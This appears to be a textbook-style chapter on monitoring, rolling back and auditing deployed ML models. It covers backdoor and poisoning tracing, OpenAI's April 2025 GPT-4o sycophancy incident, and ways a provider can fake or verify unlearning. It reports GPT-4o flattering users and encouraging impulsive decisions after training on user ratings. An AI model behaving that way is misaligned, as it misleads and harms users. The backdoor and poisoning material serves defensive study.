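Checking many classes creates false alarms. With 100 classes of 50 photos each, an alarm set at two standard errors would go off for about two classes in every update even if no class had got worse. At three standard errors, a false alarm would occur in about one of every eight updates, but a class's accuracy would have to fall by about 18 points to trigger the alarm. Detecting a five-point fall at that threshold would take roughly 650 photos per class, or 65,000 in total. The provider can focus on the classes where mistakes matter most, and use new photos to retest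 any class that sets off an alarm.

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a safety test, the provider can be 95% confident only that the model's true failure rate on similar requests is below about 1%. This bound does not apply to requests that contain an attacker's secret trigger.

Live traffic provides much larger samples. If users normally correct 2% of tags, a rise to 2.2% across 100,000 photos is about 4.5 standard errors. But corrections only measure faults that users notice and dislike. A live test also puts two versions in service at once. Like any overlap between versions, it should be short and return no confidence scores.

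### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's tests but made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, longer one to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including the reward signal based on users' ratings and better use of feedback, memory and newer data. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward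 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

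The live comparison was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the update had used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to earn more of them whether or not its answers are good. A live test should therefore include at least one measure that training did not reward, such as expert grades for a random sample of answers.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

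Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and that behaviour problems could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and live results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

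Nobody appears to have attacked the model by planting ratings, and honest users' ratings would have been enough to cause the shift. The incident is still the best documented case of user feedback helping to spoil a shared model, because the provider published the training change, the test results, the overruled warnings and the dates. However, the evidence comes from the provider, which called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

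### Splitting the batch

When a candidate fails, the provider can look for the cause by leaving out half of the batch, retraining and testing again. If one operation among 2,300 is responsible, repeated halving finds it in at most 12 rounds. This is practical if the model takes an hour to train, but not if it takes a month.

Halving can fail when several operations cause the fault together. If an attacker planted 250 poisoned records, a random split might leave about 125 in each half, which may be too few for the backdoor to work, in which case both halves would pass. It is better to group operations by linked account, upload date and type, and leave one group at a time out of the full batch. OpenAI's experience supports this, since changes that looked good separately had a bad effect together.

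If deleting camouflage samples activated a backdoor, splitting the batch to find the cause will identify only the deletions. The provider still has to find the poisoned records in the remaining data.

### Estimating each record's influence

Gradients offer a way to search without retraining. Let g_z be the gradient on a training record z, and g_bad the gradient on the faulty output. The provider calculates

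score(z) = ⟨g_z, g_bad⟩

If the score is high, training on z makes the fault more likely.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough for large datasets by compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They tested the scores on models that had started giving harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. When an insecure example was randomly paired with a similar secure one, the insecure example scored higher 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores like these can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but they are not accurate enough to justify accusing a contributor.

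### Tracing a failure in "Poison Forensics"

The harm from poisoning is hard to trace to single records because poisoned records work as a group. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used influence functions, an older way to estimate each record's effect, to trace a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

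Their own method starts from one observed failure, such as a photo of a dog with a sticker that the model tagged "bicycle":

1. It estimates how each training record affects the weights and sorts the records into two clusters with different effects.
2. It makes a copy of the model approximately unlearn one cluster, then shows the copy the dog photo again.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong tag as before, the cluster is innocent and the method sets it aside.
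4. It divides the remaining records again, and stops when it can't find another innocent cluster.

In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after a copy of the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 after a copy unlearned a poisoned one, so the clusters were easy to tell apart. Approximate unlearning is much less risky here than for answering deletion requests because the provider never releases these copies.

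Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, tracing had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8%. It took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Attackers who tried to disguise their records mostly weakened their attacks. In one face-recognition test, adding 10,000 decoy records cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%, while precision fell only to 94.1%.

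These tests used image and malware classifiers, and the standard backdoor attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker needs. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 records. Despite the method's high precision, at the reported rates it would also wrongly flag about 25 clean records, which could harm innocent users. The provider should check who supplied the flagged records and what they contain before it closes anyone's account.

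### Tracing faults in language models

Later research applies tracing to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests it on harmful fine-tuning data, backdoors and contaminated knowledge. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) uses reports of malicious code completions to look for the fine-tuning files that caused them.

Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's fault to its preference data and checked the result by retraining. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless answers to find a direction for the fault, then looked for preference pairs where the difference between the chosen and rejected answers pointed the same way. Many of the closest matches had the labels backwards, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. Nobody had planted these pairs; an automated process had collected answers from 20 models and used another model to grade them.

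The table shows the harmful answer rate after removing the highest-ranked pairs from a set of 378,341 and retraining the model. The rate was 7.6% before any pairs were removed.

| How they ranked the pairs | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | $30 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Toxicity scores from a language model | $500 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
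| Random choice | None | 6.8% | 6.7% |

Removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.2%, so differences of about one percentage point could come from chance in the retraining. The method that needed the least computation did best with 30,000 removals, but a provider that wants to discard as little data as possible might prefer toxicity scores. The study covered one family of models and one fault.

Removing everything from the four most suspicious source models worked even better, cutting the rate to 1.2% with the best ranking method. This supports tracing faults to contributors as well as to records. In federated learning, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) aims to find the malicious participants directly.

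### Why the old model is not a clean backup

Restoring an earlier model also restores the influence of records deleted since then. Suppose the photo service releases an update on Monday that removes the influence of Maria's tattoo picture, then discovers a backdoor on Thursday. If it restores last week's model, her picture affects the tags again, as do the week's other deleted photos. If nobody noticed the backdoor for four weeks, going back to the last good version would restore the influence of about 9,200 deleted photos.

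Data protection regulators have considered a similar problem with ordinary backups. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to systems they restore after a breach. Half of the responding authorities had concerns about how companies delete data from backups. The UK ICO's *Right to erasure* requires companies to put such data "beyond use" until they can overwrite it. Neither document specifically covers trained models. By analogy, keeping an old model in locked storage might be acceptable for a time, but rolling back to it would put it back into use.

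The deletion guarantee in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) assumes that the provider keeps no earlier checkpoints or cached gradients that involve deleted records, so a provider relying on it cannot keep such checkpoints for rollback.

### Replaying the valid operations

The provider needs a model that keeps the valid changes and leaves out the harmful ones. If D is the training set of the last good version, the new training set is

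D_fixed = (D ∪ A) \ (G ∪ P)

where A is everything added since, G is the valid deletions and P is the records that tracing identified as harmful. A deletion sent from a stolen account doesn't belong in G, so that photo stays. A contributor's request to delete their own camouflage photos does belong in G, since P covers the poison. The provider then repeats every release test and adds the input that exposed the fault.

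The provider still has to serve a model while it retrains. If the poison affects only a few of the photo service's 20 submodels, the provider can leave those out of the vote without bringing back any deleted photos. It might also be able to block the affected tag, much as OpenAI changed its system prompt as a first step. If it has to go back to the old model, it should return tags without scores, set a date for withdrawing that model, and assume that the original deletion deadlines still apply.

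A detailed training log makes the replay more precise. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the order of the records, the random seeds and the learning rate throughout training. To remove a record, the system loads a checkpoint from before the record was first used and repeats the later steps with a blank in the record's place. For models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit. Because the random choices are the same in each run, a provider could also use replay to see exactly what one group of operations had changed.

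Replay saves little work when the deletions are scattered through the training run. If m deleted records are placed at random, the provider must repeat on average about m/(m + 1) of the run, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. In one test where all the deleted records came late in the run, the system repeated only 41% of the steps. Replay is therefore better suited to undoing last week's uploads than to deleting photos from across the whole collection. It also requires the same software and hardware set-up as the original run. The tests used only one graphics processor at a time.

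The provider may also have to repeat its data cleaning. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) studies filters that drop a record if it resembles an earlier one. If such a filter had dropped a friend's near-copy of Maria's picture, rerunning it without her picture would let the copy in. Replaying the training from the old filtered list would miss this change, but repeating the filter first could mean training on another picture of the same tattoo. A reviewer should check such replacements before the run starts.

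The provider also has to decide how long to keep rollback copies. A service that updates its model weekly might keep four, which gives it a month to notice a fault. After that, it can rebuild the model from the stored records that remain, which takes longer but doesn't bring back a model trained on deleted data.

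## Keeping an audit log and proving that a deletion was done

If Maria asks a year from now whether the photo service stopped using her tattoo picture, the staff who handled her request may have left, and the service should have destroyed the model trained on the picture. The service can then answer only from records it made at the time. An audit log is a record of data operations and model updates that nobody can alter without detection. It helps an honest provider answer false accusations and catch careless or dishonest staff, but it does much less to convince someone who suspects the provider itself.

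### What the log should contain

The table shows an invented entry for Maria's deletion.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | R-48213, received 18 November 2026, reply due by 18 December |
| Requester | Contributor reference 7c1e, verified by login and email confirmation |
| Record | Photo 3118402, salted hash 91b7… |
| Decision and reason | Accepted, code 1 (own upload), no linked accounts found |
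| Stored copy | Erased 18 November, backups due for overwriting by 16 December |
| Method and settings | Full retraining of 20 submodels with new random shards, training code 5.2, seed 60417 |
| Training data | Hash of the complete list of record numbers used |
| Model before | Version 2026-47, hash of weights c40d… |
| Model after | Version 2026-48, hash of weights 2fa8… |
| Tests | Accuracy 90.2% before and 90.1% after, backdoor scan passed, safety tests passed |
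| Approval | Staff members 112 and 87 |
| Release | 23 November 2026, old version withdrawn the same day, rollback copy due for destruction on 21 December |

The service would write each deletion's record in stages as the request progressed, and correct a mistake by adding an entry instead of editing an old one. It needs to add a separate entry when it destroys the rollback copy. All the deletions in a weekly batch share the same training run, tests and release, so the service can store those details once and refer to them in each record.

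The provider should log refused deletion requests just as carefully, because it may have to defend its reasons to a regulator. Entries for uploads, ratings and fine-tuning jobs include the screening result and the customer's settings instead of the deletion method.

Engineers tracing a fault can also use the list of record numbers to find which versions trained on a suspicious record. Before training starts, the provider can compare each new list with all past deletions, which would catch a deleted photo that somebody had accidentally restored from a backup.

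### Making changes to the log detectable

An employee who forgot a deletion might add it to the log later with a false date. Limiting who can edit the log helps, but whoever administers those limits could still change it. The usual remedy is to make any later change visible.

The file fingerprints that the photo service stores come from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing one character of the input produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

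In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry₁)

h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry₃, h₂)

If someone changes the first entry, its hash h₁ no longer matches, and neither do the later hashes h₂ and h₃. Removing or inserting an entry also breaks the chain. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change, so somebody outside the company has to hold a recent hash for comparison.

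A chain is also awkward for checking one entry. To confirm that hers leads to the latest hash, Maria would need data about every later entry, which is about 120,000 in a year. A Merkle tree shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

left = H(a, b)

right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

If Maria's entry has the hash a, the provider gives her only b and "right". She calculates "left" from a and b, then the root from "left" and "right", and compares the result with the published root. For a month with 10,000 entries, she needs 14 hashes, because 14 rounds of pairing cover up to 16,384 entries.

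As a last step, the provider sends the log's root hash each day to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. The service learns nothing about the entries, and the provider can't later produce a different log with the same root hash. The provider should also publish the root hash, because otherwise it could keep two logs and show different ones to different people.

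These measures show that an entry hasn't changed since its timestamp, but not that it was true. If an employee writes that the service retrained without Maria's picture when it did not, the log will preserve the false statement. With daily timestamps, an insider has up to a day to rewrite an entry unnoticed. A request that nobody logged also leaves no gap in the chain.

The provider can reduce the risk that a request is left out of the log by sending each requester a signed receipt as soon as the request arrives. If the log has no matching entry, the receipt is evidence that the provider received the request. To make false entries harder, the training system itself should write and sign the record list and the model hashes, with a key that the training staff don't hold.

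### Recording a deletion without keeping the data

Storing a hash in place of a photo keeps the photo out of the log, but a plain hash doesn't hide data that someone can guess. Suppose the log contains hashes of deleted tag corrections, each combining a photo number and a tag. With 5 million photos and 1,000 possible tags, there are only 5 billion possible corrections. One modern graphics card can calculate billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so someone who stole the log could work out every correction in it within seconds. Hashed phone numbers and email addresses can be guessed the same way.

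*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) states that the hashes it uses hide the data only if the range of possible inputs is large enough. A photo meets that condition, since nobody can guess every pixel. But Maria's former partner has a copy of the photo, so if he got hold of the log, he could hash the file and search for the result. European data protection authorities concluded in a 2014 opinion that hashing pseudonymises data but does not make it anonymous.

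The provider can log a keyed hash, H(key, data), and keep the secret key outside the log. Nobody can test a guess about the data without the key, but the provider can still recognise the same file if someone uploads it again. Anyone who steals both the key and the log can test guesses.

A salted hash is safer for the log. The provider generates a long random number, the salt, for each entry and records H(salt, data). It puts the salt in Maria's receipt so she can later show which file the entry concerned. Once the period for complaints has passed, the provider destroys its own copy of the salt. The hash stays in the log, so the chain remains intact, but nobody without the salt can connect the entry to the picture. If the provider also wants to block repeat uploads, it can keep keyed hashes in a separate list with an expiry date.

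The log should also leave out names, because nobody can edit it and somebody may ask to have their name erased. It should identify people only by random references such as 7c1e, with a separate table that the provider can edit linking those references to names. It is also better for reviewers to choose from a list of numbered reasons than to type their own, because an explanation such as "intimate picture, uploaded by ex-husband" adds new sensitive data to a permanent record.

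### The AI Act and official guidance

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 15, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of these systems, calls for measures against poisoned training data where appropriate. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later training.

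None of these three articles applies yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the stand-alone category includes tools for recruitment, employee monitoring and promotion. The photo service probably falls outside it, but a company that uses a fine-tuned model to rank job applicants would fall within it. Even for that company, Article 12 mainly concerns events that reveal risks or help to monitor the system in use. It doesn't list deletion requests, so a log could satisfy the article and still lack most of the fields in Maria's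 entry. The GDPR is more demanding here because it already requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its principles.

Official security advice comes closer to describing the log that a provider needs. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published guidance on AI data security jointly with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using a signed, append-only ledger to track where data came from, hashes to check that data hasn't changed, and digital signatures to authenticate revisions. The guidance isn't binding, and its advice on deletion covers wiping storage devices but doesn't address trained models.

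### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

So far we have assumed that the provider is honest, though some of its staff may not be. But a provider may also want to fake deletions, because retraining is expensive and can make the model less accurate. A regulator who suspects this might ask to inspect the weights.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that inspecting the weights can't prove that a deletion was done. Each training step changes the weights using the average gradient of a batch of records, and different batches can have the same average. For example, the delivery-time model might be at w = 2, with parcels that all went 100 kilometres. One batch contains the deleted parcel, which took three days, and another that took two. Their gradients are −1 and 0, which average −0.5. A second batch, without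 the deleted parcel, has parcels that took 1.5 and 3.5 days. Their gradients are 0.5 and −1.5, which also average −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves w to 2.05, so nobody can tell from w which parcels the provider used.

A detailed training record doesn't prove that a deletion was done either. Even if the provider hands over the weights and the batch used at every step, an auditor who repeats the steps has to accept small differences in the results, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest provider can therefore take the record of the original training run and replace the batches that contained deleted data with others that produce nearly the same update, without changing the final weights.

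Thudi and colleagues tried this kind of forgery on a small network for handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without the image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 0.000001. It stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew every replacement from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set. Larger batches made forgery much easier because their average updates vary less.

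The experiment covered one small network, and the researchers accept that a stricter check might catch their forgeries. The timestamped log would also expose the simplest forgery, in which the provider claims to have retrained from new random weights but leaves the model unchanged, because the model's hash would be the same before and after.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can only offer auditable evidence that it ran a particular procedure. This limits what anyone can prove about a successful deletion, but a failed deletion can still be obvious. For example, if a chat assistant recites a home address that someone asked to have deleted, the deletion has failed, whatever is in the training records.

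### Cryptographic proofs of the procedure

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a way to prove that a provider ran an agreed procedure, without showing anyone the data or the model. It relies on a SNARK, a short proof that a computation was correct, which others can check without seeing its private inputs. The protocol works as follows:

1. The provider and its users agree on the training and unlearning algorithms.
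2. The provider publishes hashes of the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records.
3. After training, it proves that the agreed algorithm produced this model from these records.
4. After a deletion, it proves that it ran the unlearning algorithm, moved the records to the deleted list and left no record on both lists.
5. It gives each requester a few hashes which show that their record is on the deleted list.

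Every later update must include a proof that the two lists still don't overlap, so the provider can't quietly put the record back. Users would have to check every proof, including those for updates that don't involve them, or trust an auditor to do so.

Computation time is the main obstacle. The table gives times on a server with two processors, for 100 training records of ten numbers each.

| Task | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
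|---|---|---|
| Train a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Remove 10 records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Remove 10 records by subtracting their logged updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Remove 10 records by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Train a network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Proving time grew in proportion to the amount of data. At the rate for the linear model, a proof for 5 million records would take about 157 days, and a linear model with ten inputs is too simple to tag photos. Better proof systems should reduce the time, but it is still far too long to be practical.

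Gradient ascent takes the least compute to prove, but the proof gives little evidence of what information the model still retains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that running an approximate method faithfully doesn't guarantee complete removal.

The protocol also doesn't cover two ways a provider could cheat. The provider could add the same photo again under a fake user's name, which would give it a new identifier. It could also supply every required proof for the new model but keep answering queries with the old one. Secure hardware that signs a statement of which program it ran is a faster alternative to a SNARK, but users have to trust the manufacturer, and attackers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

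A provider can cheat even when it does retrain the model. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that retrains without the deleted records, replacing each one wherever the original run used it with the most similar remaining record that has the same label. Every training step is correct and no batch contains deleted data, so an exact check passes, but the new model still learns much of what it would have learned from the deleted records.

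How much this would harm Maria is debatable. The model would have trained on somebody else's tattoo instead of hers, and it would be less likely to memorise details found only in her picture. The provider would also have to do a full retraining, so its main gain would be accuracy. Zhang and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it reuses the original training steps, but it gets past only some of the checks. An auditor could make both versions harder to carry out by choosing the random seed that sets the order of the records, which would stop the provider from selecting its own batches.

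### Tests that outsiders can run

Most users can only query the model, so researchers have looked for ways to test deletion from its answers. In one kind of test, the user plants a backdoor in their own uploads, asks for deletion and checks whether the trigger still works. A provider that screens uploads for poisoned data should reject those files, since it can't distinguish a privacy test from an attack.

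According to *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the test also measures the wrong thing, because approximate unlearning can erase a backdoor much faster than it erases ordinary records. The trigger may stop working while the model still retains what it learned from the user's real photos. Their alternative hides a personal mark in each genuine record and trains the model to learn the marks along with its normal task. The provider has to run this training and must be honest until the deletion request arrives.

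Membership inference can check a deletion without planted data, but a false alarm could wrongly suggest that an honest provider kept the record. The most accurate versions require training new models for each record tested, which can take more computation than the retraining they are meant to check. They also give only a yes-or-no answer, so they can't show how much of a record's influence approximate unlearning may have left behind.

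A dishonest provider can also fake the answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes two ways to fake deletion in image classifiers. The first simulates the deletion of a whole class by changing only the model's last layer, so that the model seems unable to identify that class reliably. The second simulates the deletion of individual pictures. It leaves the model unchanged, intercepts queries containing those exact pictures, and returns the model's saved answer for a similar picture it was never trained on.

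The table shows how often each test accepted the fakes, averaged over three datasets.

| Test | What it examines | Fake class deletions accepted | Fake picture deletions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether answers are right | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| LiRA | Signs of membership in the training set | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| TAPE | Differences between the old and new answers | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| TruVRF | Gradients | 84.3% | 20.4% |
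| RUV | Internal activity | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The first three tests use only the model's outputs, which the provider controls. On average, they accepted 97.0% of the fake class deletions and 97.7% of the fake picture deletions. An auditor may be able to expose the second fake more easily than these tests did, because it recognises only exact copies. Slightly recompressed pictures should get the model's real answers, unless the provider has also prepared for near-copies.

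The last test, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), is the researchers' proposal. The auditor runs the old and new models on the deleted pictures and on similar pictures that should have stayed. RUV measures four changes inside the network: which units are active, how far each picture's internal representation has moved, which other pictures are closest to it, and how well similar pictures still support it. It then compares these changes between the deleted and retained pictures, and shuffles the two groups many times to find how large a difference chance could produce. A deletion passes if at least two of the four differences are large enough.

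RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine class deletions and 94.9% of genuine picture deletions, averaged over six unlearning methods and the three datasets. It also rejected most models that had only trained for longer or had unlearned the wrong pictures. But even full retraining passed only about 96% of the time when it removed individual pictures, so an honest provider that retrained and was audited every week would fail about two audits a year.

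Partial deletions are a more serious weakness. When the researchers removed only three-quarters of the requested data, RUV still accepted 84.2% of the class deletions and 64.7% of the picture deletions. The main tests for individual pictures removed 10% of the training set, so they are poor evidence about a request like Maria's to delete a single photo. All the models tested were image classifiers.

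RUV needs access to the internal activity of both models, and it assumes that the software reports this activity accurately. The fakes in the test left most or all of the network unchanged, which is what RUV is designed to detect. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes would take a lot of resources, but they didn't test RUV against a provider that tried to.

### Spot checks for the photo service

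The photo service can offer stronger evidence than any of these tests, because its submodels are small enough for an auditor to retrain. The auditor supplies the random seed before a training run. After the run, the service timestamps the training lists, the code version and the weights of all 20 submodels. Once these are timestamped, the auditor chooses one submodel at random, retrains it with the same software and hardware, and compares the weights. This takes about a twentieth of the compute of a full run.

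If the service ignored deletions in every submodel, one check would reveal it. If it ignored them in only one of the 20 submodels each week, a single check would have a 5% chance of detecting this, and ten checks in different weeks would have about a 40% chance. The auditor should also send ordinary queries to the public service and compare the answers with those of the audited submodels, in case the service is running a different model.

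No auditor could afford to repeat the months of training behind a large chat assistant. The provider can let an auditor inspect the lists of training data, search them for text about the person who requested deletion, and query the model, but none of these checks proves that the deleted data no longer influences the weights.
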